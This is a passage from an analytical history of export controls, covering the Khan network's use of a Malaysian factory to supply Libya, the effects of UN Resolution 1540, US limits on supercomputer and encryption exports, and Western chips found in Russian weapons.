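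The office thought it probably impossible to say how much delay all this had caused, but it offered some guesses. Without controls, South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six, and Iraq might have had one before it invaded Kuwait. The guess about Iraq is weaker, because one of Iraq's main enrichment projects ran years late even though no control list restricted it. Argentina and Brazil are better examples. The office believed that refusals of foreign technology had probably slowed their nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to join the non-proliferation system. If so, the delay mattered because their politics changed in the meantime, and it would have achieved much less against a government that never changed its mind.

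Some officials in developing countries suspected that the controls were really meant to hold back their industries. The office replied with figures for 1992, when the United States approved $319.5 million of exports controlled for chemical or biological reasons and refused only $7.4 million. The office recognised elsewhere that such figures leave out sales that companies never attempted.

It also warned that newly industrialising countries outside the supplier groups were becoming possible sources for weapons programmes, and Malaysia became one within ten years.

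### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan in the 1970s. The Dispatch (2021) reports that his network later sold substantial nuclear equipment and help to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea already had a way to build a bomb with plutonium, and the network also helped it towards enriched uranium. The network made its first offer to Iran in 1987, before most of the reforms, so the sales to Libya, which ran from the late 1990s to 2003, are the fairer test of the new controls.

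Khan's network offered Libya a centrifuge plant with technical support and also sold information on how to build a weapon. Centrifuge parts had been on the suppliers' trigger lists since the 1980s, so a manufacturer in a member state could not openly export them to Libya. The network had many of the parts made in Malaysia, which belonged to none of the supplier groups.

The order looked like ordinary business. According to the Taipei Times (2004), a Dubai company called Gulf Technical Industries negotiated a $3.4 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which built a factory near Kuala Lumpur to fill it. SCOPE belonged to an oil and gas group whose largest shareholder was the Malaysian prime minister's son. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, brought SCOPE the work. The Malaysian police report, which Iran Watch reproduces, calls him a trusted confidant of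 the Pakistani "arms expert". Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, worked at the factory as a consultant and set up the machines.

The factory needed materials and machine tools, the kind of goods the 1992 list was meant to cover. But a licensing officer who saw an order from Malaysia had little reason to worry, because the country had almost no nuclear industry. The network sent designs electronically to a country nobody was watching and had the sensitive work done there, which Kidd and Hobbs call "second-tier proliferation".

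SCOPE shipped the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003, according to a company statement summarised in OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. Dubai was useful because the port handled so much legitimate cargo that the parts were easy to lose track of. By the early 2000s, more than a quarter of the United Arab Emirates' imports were for re-export. Dubai's re-exports to Iran alone rose from 2.8 billion dirhams in 1998 to 7.4 billion (about $2 billion) in 2002. Kidd and Hobbs stress that very little of this trade, if any, had to do with weapons.

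In October 2003, American and British intelligence services had a ship called the BBC China stopped on its way to Libya. It was carrying centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Dawn reported that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had not known where they were going and had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December.

The new controls had therefore failed to stop the parts from being made or shipped, and intelligence agencies caught them instead. The 1992 list and the notices of refused licences bound only members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A catch-all law in Europe could work only if someone suspected a Malaysian engineering firm.

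Kidd and Hobbs still see some evidence of progress. Unlike Iraq, Khan's network did not use Britain as a direct supplier, and they take this as a sign that stricter British controls had deterred it. They may be right, but Khan's oldest contacts were in continental Europe, so he may not have needed British firms. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) found that the network had also recruited suppliers inside Nuclear Suppliers Group member states. The controls seem most likely to have made the network's business slower and more roundabout without coming close to ending it.

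### Light punishments

Pakistan's government pardoned Khan and kept him under house arrest. According to Time, it lifted the restrictions on his movements inside the country in 2009 and never let the IAEA interview him. Malaysian police detained Tahir but released him in 2008 without finding that he had broken any law. Malaysia's controls on nuclear technology were so weak that much of what he did there was legal.

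European courts did little more. Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) found that most of Khan's accomplices were still free two years after President George W. Bush declared the network broken. Germany convicted the engineer Gotthard Lerch, but expected to credit the time he had already spent in custody and on trial and let him serve the rest on probation. The Arms Control Association reports that prosecutors elsewhere had trouble getting admissible evidence.

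The clearest case was in Switzerland, where Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich admitted knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. In 2012 a court sentenced the brothers to 50 and 41 months in prison and gave their father a suspended sentence of 24 months, according to The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012). All three were freed because of a plea bargain and the time they had already served.

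The Tinners had also been working for the CIA. The Swiss government had destroyed some of their files, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* names the United States as a major beneficiary of the plea bargain, because the deal probably kept evidence of the CIA's role out of court. The trial of Matrix Churchill's executives had collapsed for a related reason. Intelligence services learn most about a network from people inside it, who then become very awkward to prosecute.

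### Resolution 1540

The supplier groups could not oblige Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates to adopt export controls. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to deal with that problem. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "a threat to international peace and security". That kind of finding allows the Council to bind every UN member. The resolution requires each state to keep these weapons from non-state groups and to maintain "appropriate effective" export controls.

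The resolution only partly fitted the case, because Khan's network was a private supplier but its customers were governments. It also had no control list of its own and left each state to judge which controls were appropriate and effective.

By November 2025, 185 states had reported on what they had done to carry out Resolution 1540 and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). These reports show which laws a state says it has or plans to pass, but not whether anyone enforces them. Only 39 states had submitted a plan for carrying out the resolution. The committee's latest full review, in 2022, found significant progress, but its chair still described full implementation as a "long-term task". The committee approved its first technical guide to export controls in September 2025, more than 21 years after the resolution made those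 controls compulsory.

In March 2026 the committee had no chair and had filled only six of its nine expert posts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia insists that the committee direct them strictly. The United States has complained that one Council member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee must finish its next full review by December 2027.

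South-east Asia, where the network had its parts made, has been slow to adopt export controls. Malaysia passed a law on strategic trade in 2010, six years after the resolution. By 2026, half a century after Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts, only six of ASEAN's eleven members had export control laws, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (UNODA, 2026).

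## Controls on powerful computers and encryption, 1980s to 2006

CoCom's members restricted computer exports long before the nuclear suppliers agreed on a dual-use list. Computers kept getting faster, so a limit that covered only a few supercomputers could, within a few years, cover an ordinary engineer's workstation. Officials had to keep deciding whether to raise the limit.

### Why governments controlled computers

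*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. A country needs powerful computers to make later generations of weapons smaller and more efficient. It can also use them to simulate explosions, which reduces the number of real tests and helps hide its progress. But the quality of a simulation depends on its data, most of which comes from earlier tests.

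The value of a computer to a nuclear programme therefore depends on what the programme has already done. In June 1998 the US Department of Energy concluded that China would gain the most from more powerful computers, especially if a treaty banned all testing. According to GAO, the department thought India and Pakistan could also make better use of computers after their tests that May. Russia had so much test experience that it would mainly gain confidence in its existing weapons. A new nuclear state could probably make only a simple bomb, for which a personal computer was good enough. So these controls could do little about a country in the position Iraq was in during the 1980s.

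Nuclear weapons were only one reason for the controls. Code-breakers need speed because a message may be worthless by the time a slow machine has deciphered it. Navies use computers to pick out the sound of a submarine, and commanders use them to combine reports from many sources during a battle. Aircraft designers can manage with slower machines, but they work much better if they get results overnight.

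### Measuring computers in MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer needed a licence if the buyer was in a communist country. The United States lifted this requirement for the first personal computers in January 1985, because manufacturers worldwide were making them by the million. Japanese companies had also begun to compete with American supercomputer makers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their controls on supercomputers. For seven years they worked from a list of the roughly ten fastest models.

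In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom had adopted MTOPS as its measure the year before. The formula took the theoretical calculation rate of each processing element, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the element handled, and combined the results into one score. It used only facts about the hardware, so nobody had to run a program to rate a machine. But two computers with the same score could perform very differently on the same problem, partly because the formula took little account of how quickly data moved inside them.

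Computers faster than 195 MTOPS were classed as supercomputers, and their buyers might have to accept special safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or limits on who could use the machine. A separate threshold, which varied by destination, determined whether an exporter needed a licence. In autumn 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the licence requirement for computers below 195 MTOPS going to most of the world, but not to China or the former Soviet bloc.

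The administration also wanted to raise the threshold for a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the old limit because workstations were already passing it. The new threshold, in force from February 1994, was only 1,500 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japanese objections, while Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

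### The Stanford study of 1995

A year later the administration was reviewing the limits again, and the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that computer controls made sense only if some important military problems needed powerful computers, potential adversaries were able to work on those problems, and there was a practical way to control the machines.

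They used these conditions to look for a threshold. Its lower bound was the most powerful computer that governments could not control or that an adversary already had. Its upper bound was the computing power needed for the least demanding military task that such a computer could not handle. The lower bound rises every year as computers improve, while the computing power needed for a given task stays the same or falls as programmers find more efficient methods. The two bounds will therefore eventually meet unless new, more demanding tasks appear.

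Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by six factors. A computer was harder to control if it was small, if owners could easily upgrade it, or if it was old enough that they were reselling it. The other three factors were how many were in use, whether the maker sold through dealers, and the price of the cheapest version. The study gave only rough figures for these factors. For example, companies' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

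Goodman and colleagues' main example was the Silicon Graphics Challenge. Several thousand were in use, and dealers had sold many of them. A customer could buy a small version and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. They thought that such a machine could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed.

On this basis they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, which left little room for a useful threshold. The researchers had only about three months for the work and warned that much of the data on military computing was poor.

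### Four tiers of countries

Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. The rules sorted countries into four tiers, based on factors such as their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, though it had to keep records |
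| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea | For almost any computer, and officials would normally refuse |

The civilian limit for tier 3 was close to the level that the Stanford study predicted would be beyond control by 1997. The military limit was much lower, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. The lower limit may still have been reasonable, because governments can forbid a company to sell a computer to a weapons laboratory even if they cannot trace every machine.

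But the company now had to work out for itself whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. Many Chinese state enterprises had close ties to the armed forces, and often only the US government had the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project called the arrangement a "dishonor system", because an exporter could profit by not checking buyers too closely.

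### Sales to Russia and China

The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330, although GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change. Most of the machines went to American allies. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 and India 19, all without individual licences.

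Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences to sell computers to Russia's atomic energy ministry, but the administration turned them down. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold several to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company's head said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, and admitted "we were naïve". Johnston notes that the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and that a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design centre.

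Another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, illegally received 17 computers from IBM. (McLoughlin and Fergusson give the number as 16.) In July 1998 the subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation. The United States demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed instead to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The centre opened in October 1999.

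American officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, China. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong, which was in tier 2, had reportedly sold it without a licence. China returned the computer in November 1997.

Congress responded the same month with a law that required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence. The department also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

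As with machine tools, a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what it was used for. Officials at the American nuclear laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to hide. An expert could have examined the machine's internal records, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. Some licences allowed the government to inspect records or monitor a computer remotely, but Commerce officials said that they no longer reviewed the records and did no remote monitoring, which they regarded as the exporter's job.

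China had refused all such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. By January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls.

### The auditors' case against the study

In September 1998 a GAO audit of the decision to relax the controls found that the Stanford study had offered no empirical evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were, or soon would be, uncontrollable. The study's thresholds for the six factors were vague, and it had not calculated what tracking the machines would cost. It also had not examined what China or Russia could do with the computers, although the government had asked it to. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration had not assessed these possible uses itself before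 changing the rules.

GAO also found little foreign supply. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with the Americans worldwide, two said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third did not provide usable figures. A German company had made a few sales. American manufacturers could not name a sale in those countries that they had lost to a foreign competitor. American officials believed that China's own best machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and one said Russia had never built anything faster than that. Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones, which probably helped keep foreign supply low.

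The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" and that the relevant measure was how many computers were already in circulation. Both sides could be right, because to some extent they were answering different questions. The Stanford researchers had mainly asked whether governments could keep track of American computers, while the auditors asked whether a buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States was creating foreign availability by exporting computer parts.

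The United States let India's weather bureau have a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists away from it. Cray applied to sell India another machine in 1990, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. By then Indian engineers had built a supercomputer called Param from American and British processors that were on general sale. Industry lobbyists called the lost sale "a horror story". Supporters of the controls argued that the delay had held up India's nuclear weapons work, but Johnston cites no evidence that it did.

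GAO's auditors did not try to decide where the limit should have been, as a GAO official explained at the hearing published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). But the Stanford researchers were plainly right about where computing was going. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would have covered many of the machines in ordinary shops. American engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

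They were less clearly right about the dates. In 1998 a fast personal computer was still rated at about 400 MTOPS, and the disputed machines were expensive computers with several processors. American companies exported 3,967 computers above 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997. That may have been too many to track, but only 220 went to tier 3 countries, close to the lowest of the companies' estimates of how many they could manage.

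The Russian cases also fit the auditors' view better. Silicon Graphics had sold computers directly to one of the weapons laboratories, and an IBM subsidiary admitted to illegal exports to the other, so the laboratories had not found these machines on an untraceable second-hand market. When companies had applied for licences to sell to the Russian ministry, officials had refused. Licensing could probably have kept American computers out of the best-known weapons laboratories for a few more years, but not once such machines were on sale everywhere.

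### Clustering

Even a well-chosen limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around it by connecting several into a cluster, where software coordinates the machines as each works on part of a problem. At 1998 speeds, five fast personal computers together exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in tier 3, and 18 exceeded the civilian limit of 7,000. An exporter could sell any one of these computers to China without a licence.

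These sums overstate what a cluster could do. Goodman and colleagues estimated that data moved between workstations 10 to 100 times less efficiently than inside a single powerful machine. A cluster was good at work that divided into independent pieces, such as analysing a large set of images. It was much worse at forecasting the weather, because the calculation for each area depends on conditions in the surrounding areas. The Stanford study therefore did not use clusters to set its lower bound.

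IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to *High-Performance Computing* by Goodman, Levin and colleagues. The processors and workstations were on general sale, and some of the software for linking them was free. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking less powerful American machines in this way.

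Buyers could also upgrade a computer after purchase. Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that China had bought hundreds of American computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards, which raised them above 2,000. When GAO asked government agencies about such upgrades, they gave it no evidence that any country of concern had made them. The Stanford researchers suggested in 1998 that officials rate every computer at the highest speed it could reach with upgrades. GAO wanted the government to consider this, as well as requiring manufacturers to modify computers for tier 3 countries so that they could not be upgraded.

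Neither idea would have dealt with clusters. The Silicon Graphics computers at Chelyabinsk-70 were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, but GAO calculated that together they could reach 9,000 or even 14,000. To control clusters properly, the government would have had to add up the performance of every computer a buyer owned, including those from other companies and second-hand dealers.

### Why MTOPS was replaced

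After 1998 the administration raised the limits so often that they came to look as if they were based on what was already on the market. The table shows the main changes for China, Russia and the rest of tier 3, by date of announcement. The separate limit for military buyers ended in 2000.

| Announced | Licence line for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Licence line for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
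| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. In 2000 GAO complained that the administration had justified its changes by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term, and had not said which national security interests the limits were meant to protect.

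President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would have preferred to end the controls altogether, but that the 1997 law prevented it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep that law. By then the administration of George W. Bush had stopped requiring licences to export general-purpose microprocessors to civilian buyers in nearly every country, but still required them for military users in China and Russia.

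GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, all recommended dropping MTOPS in 2000 or 2001. GAO objected that the measure depended too much on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast a computer fetched data from memory. The Defense Science Board thought controls on software would be more reliable. CSIS argued that no single number could describe a system made of many linked computers, and wanted to abolish the controls. Others defended MTOPS as flawed but better than no measure.

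In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement, called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations rely on. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or trillion operations per second. The United States adopted the measure in its own rules in 2006.

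Supporters of measuring speed in teraflops argued that few computers were that fast, so their export would be easier to manage. The new measure was also better suited to scientific work. But it still measured theoretical speed, and critics pointed out that officials would have to keep raising the limit as technology improved, as they had with MTOPS.

### Encryption

The United States had a similar problem with encryption, the software that scrambles messages. Its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and strong encryption could be too hard for even their fastest computers to break. Until 1996 the government therefore classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. They could usually sell only weakened versions abroad.

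Judged by the Stanford study's six factors, software is about as hard to control as a product can be, because it has no physical size and anyone can copy it for almost nothing. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

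His supporters had meanwhile found another way to export the program. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

American companies complained that foreign competitors were free to sell strong encryption while they were not. At the end of 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

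## Commercial electronics in Iranian and Russian weapons, 2005 to 2026

Manufacturers sell computer chips so cheaply and in such numbers that governments have found them nearly as hard to control as encryption programs, which are easier to copy. Russia has used ordinary commercial chips in its missiles and drones throughout its war in Ukraine. Around 2010, Iran's nuclear programme was still looking for more specialised equipment, whose suppliers were easier to trace.

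### Pressure sensors for Iran

Pressure transducers are sensors that measure gas pressure in many kinds of factories, including plants that enrich uranium. Between 2009 and 2012 Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, conspired to send American-made transducers to Iran through China, according to Mondaq. American rules banned their export to Iran and required a licence even for China. The controls therefore covered the right item, unlike those in force when Iraq was buying. But American officials could review only the shipment to China, where a factory might have had a legitimate use for the sensors.

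Cheng supplied 1,185 transducers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, but *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, the customs agency that investigated him, puts the figure at nearly 2,000. Prosecutors also charged an Iranian, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, and two Iranian companies, Nicaro and Eyvaz. According to the Department of Justice, the indictment alleged that Cheng had supplied Eyvaz with thousands of parts with nuclear uses. An American exporter with a customer in China would probably never have heard of Eyvaz.

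American prosecutors gained custody of Cheng only because he travelled to Britain, where police arrested him in February 2014. In January 2016 a court in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison, which ICE called the longest American sentence ever for export violations. Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016) reported that the United States dropped the charges against Jamili that month as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. Cheng's sentence was much harsher than those of A. Q. Khan's accomplices, but middlemen who stayed in their home countries had little reason to fear a similar one.

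### Taking Russian weapons apart

Electronics are harder to control than nuclear equipment, as Daniel Salisbury explains in *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. A maker of very sensitive equipment may have only a few sales a year, often to customers it knows well, while the largest electronics distributors offer hundreds of thousands of products to constantly changing buyers. Military-grade parts withstand heat and shock better, but a weapons maker can sometimes use civilian versions, which fail more often but fall below the control thresholds.

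After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, researchers could look inside its newest weapons. *Silicon Lifeline*, an August 2022 RUSI report by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment. It found at least 450 different foreign components, 317 of them apparently made by American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

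Two American chip makers, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western parts, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022). Many of the parts cost a few dollars and are also used in household goods such as microwave ovens. But more than 80 of the chips had needed an American licence for export to Russia since at least 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea.

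Ukrainian officials have kept a public catalogue of such parts. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a Kyiv School of Economics study (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024), analysed the 2,797 parts the catalogue held by January 2024. Companies based in countries with export controls on Russia had made 95 per cent of them, and Chinese companies 4 per cent. By 13 November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence had listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons in War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. The catalogue gets longer whenever Ukraine takes another type of weapon apart, so its growth does not show that Russia is importing more.

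The dates on recovered chips are better evidence about the controls than the number of components catalogued. One Texas Instruments chip from a Russian cruise missile was dated 1988, according to the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*. But a drone that Ukraine shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), so Russia cannot have stockpiled them before the invasion. NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reported that Ukraine now records the serial number of every component it recovers from these new drones. A serial number could help the manufacturer work out who first bought the component.

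### Why a brand does not prove an offence

Even when a Russian weapon contains a new American-branded chip, the manufacturer may have sold it legally. Armada International's *Western Bits in Russian Kit* lists several ways this can happen. Russia may have bought the part before the controls, a dishonest dealer may have resold it, or a company in a third country may have bought it lawfully and then exported it. Analog Devices told Reuters that it had closed its Russian business and ordered its distributors to stop shipments. Texas Instruments said that its parts were designed for commercial products.

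Bilousova and colleagues used Russian customs records to follow $8.77 billion of priority goods that Russia imported between January and October 2023. For each stage of the supply chain, the table gives the share of those goods, by value, for which that stage was in a country with controls on Russia or in mainland China.

| Stage | Countries with controls | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | 41.0% |
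| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Place of final dispatch to Russia | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong companies made another 30.9 per cent of the final sales. Customs officers in Europe and America therefore had a chance to stop less than a twentieth of these goods on their way to Russia. Many of the goods had never been in a country with controls, because Western companies have long had their products made in Asia. The foreign direct product rule can still bring such goods under American controls if they were made with American technology or equipment. Bilousova and colleagues wanted the other allies to adopt a similar rule.

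Western companies' share is much smaller in the customs figures than in the catalogue of recovered parts. This is partly because the catalogue counts kinds of component found in weapons, however cheap, while the customs figures count dollars. The customs figures also include a great deal of telephone and computer equipment, much of which presumably went to civilians.

### A list made of customs codes

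The United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies banned the sale of many chips to Russia soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. These broad bans came eight years after Russia seized Crimea. The controls of 2014 had mostly targeted the long-term development of Russia's oil and gas industry.

In 2023 the allies added a common list of high-priority items for enforcement. The list identifies goods by the six-digit codes used on customs declarations worldwide, rather than by technical thresholds, so a bank clerk or customs officer can check a shipment without knowing how a chip works. But the codes are crude, since a single one covers processors and controllers of every kind, including those used in missiles and washing machines.

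According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the list had 38 codes in July 2023, when BIS published its version, and now has 50. Integrated circuits are in the top tier because Russia makes few of its own and there are few manufacturers worldwide. Lower tiers include bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. The UK government (2023) translated its version into Turkish, Kazakh, Armenian, Georgian, Uzbek and Mandarin, presumably for the countries it expected the goods to pass through.

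Manufacturers and distributors still face few binding duties beyond the controls themselves. BIS suggests that exporters of goods under nine of the codes collect information about their customers and ask for a written certificate, but these steps are voluntary, and JD Supra describes them as best practices. In October 2024 BIS advised banks to look more closely at suspicious export payments, according to BakerHostetler (2025). Bilousova and colleagues argued that companies would take more care only if governments imposed meaningful fines, because parts are very hard to trace after their first sale to a distributor. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News. That is less than one IBM subsidiary paid in 1998 for illegally exporting computers to Russia.

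Threats against foreign banks have been more effective. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report on common high-priority (CHP) goods, gives figures for one group of electronics that Russia imported from India. These imports were worth $1 million to $10 million a month in 2023 and reached $69 million in June 2024. In July an American official reportedly sent India's banking association a thinly veiled warning. Imports still rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because buyers had already placed their orders, then fell to $7 million in September. It is hard to think of a reason other than the warning for so sudden a collapse.

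The allies have much less influence over China. Chinese companies supply electronics and engines that end up in both Iranian and Russian drones and missiles, according to Bellini's *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* (2026). But in November 2026 China imposed new controls on components that Russia uses in attack drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). It is too early to know how strictly China will enforce them.

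### How far imports fell

Estimates of the fall differ widely. Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of priority goods a month from January 2021 until the invasion, and $565 million a month from March to July 2022. Imports then recovered, and in 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, only 10 per cent below the pre-invasion average. Even that may overstate the fall, because Russia had stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Excluding that quarter, the pre-invasion average was about $890 million a month, slightly less than in 2023.

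The July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a later study from the same institute, gives a much better result for the controls. It found that the value of imports had been down by more than half for an extended period. About three-quarters of the remaining imports came from China, which had supplied 25 to 30 per cent before the war. China's sales may also have peaked. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, China exported $1.9 billion of these goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, about 7 per cent less than a year earlier.

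The two Kyiv studies differ largely because they use different records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. Bilousova and colleagues had unofficial records of individual Russian imports, but those became incomplete after 2023. The 2026 editions rely on the exports to Russia that other countries report, and those countries have a reason to underreport. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts the trade, with China and Hong Kong as two important sources of error. Their figure of more than half is therefore best read as an upper limit on how far imports fell.

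Some important countries also report nothing or have stopped reporting. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority imports in 2023, publishes no figures for individual products. Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024.

Customs data are even worse at showing rerouting. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Investigation into sanctions violations* describes how analysts look for exports to Russia's neighbours that are far above the average of the previous three to five years. This method can work for a small economy such as Armenia, whose sales of restricted goods to Russia grew more than elevenfold between 2021 and 2023, but not for China, which buys so many Western chips that the share going on to Russia would be too small to notice in the total.

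*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023 product by product. For 73 per cent of the high-priority products, other countries had fully replaced what the sanctioning countries no longer sold. This figure gives every product code equal weight regardless of its importance, so the code for bearings counts as much as the code for processors.

*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, which helps separate the effect of the bans from that of the war. Direct imports of banned goods fell by 55 per cent (62 per cent in the paper's summary). Total imports of these goods, including rerouted ones, were down by 27 per cent through 2023. The 27 per cent figure is probably the most reliable estimate, although it covers all banned goods, not only those that go into weapons.

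### What Russia paid

A country that buys the same goods by a longer route should pay more for them. Fortune (2025), citing the Bank of Finland, reported that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so Russia was paying about twice as much per bearing. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study of prices across many goods, found that China's prices for restricted goods rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russia over those years, against 9 per cent for other countries (reported by UNITED24 Media).

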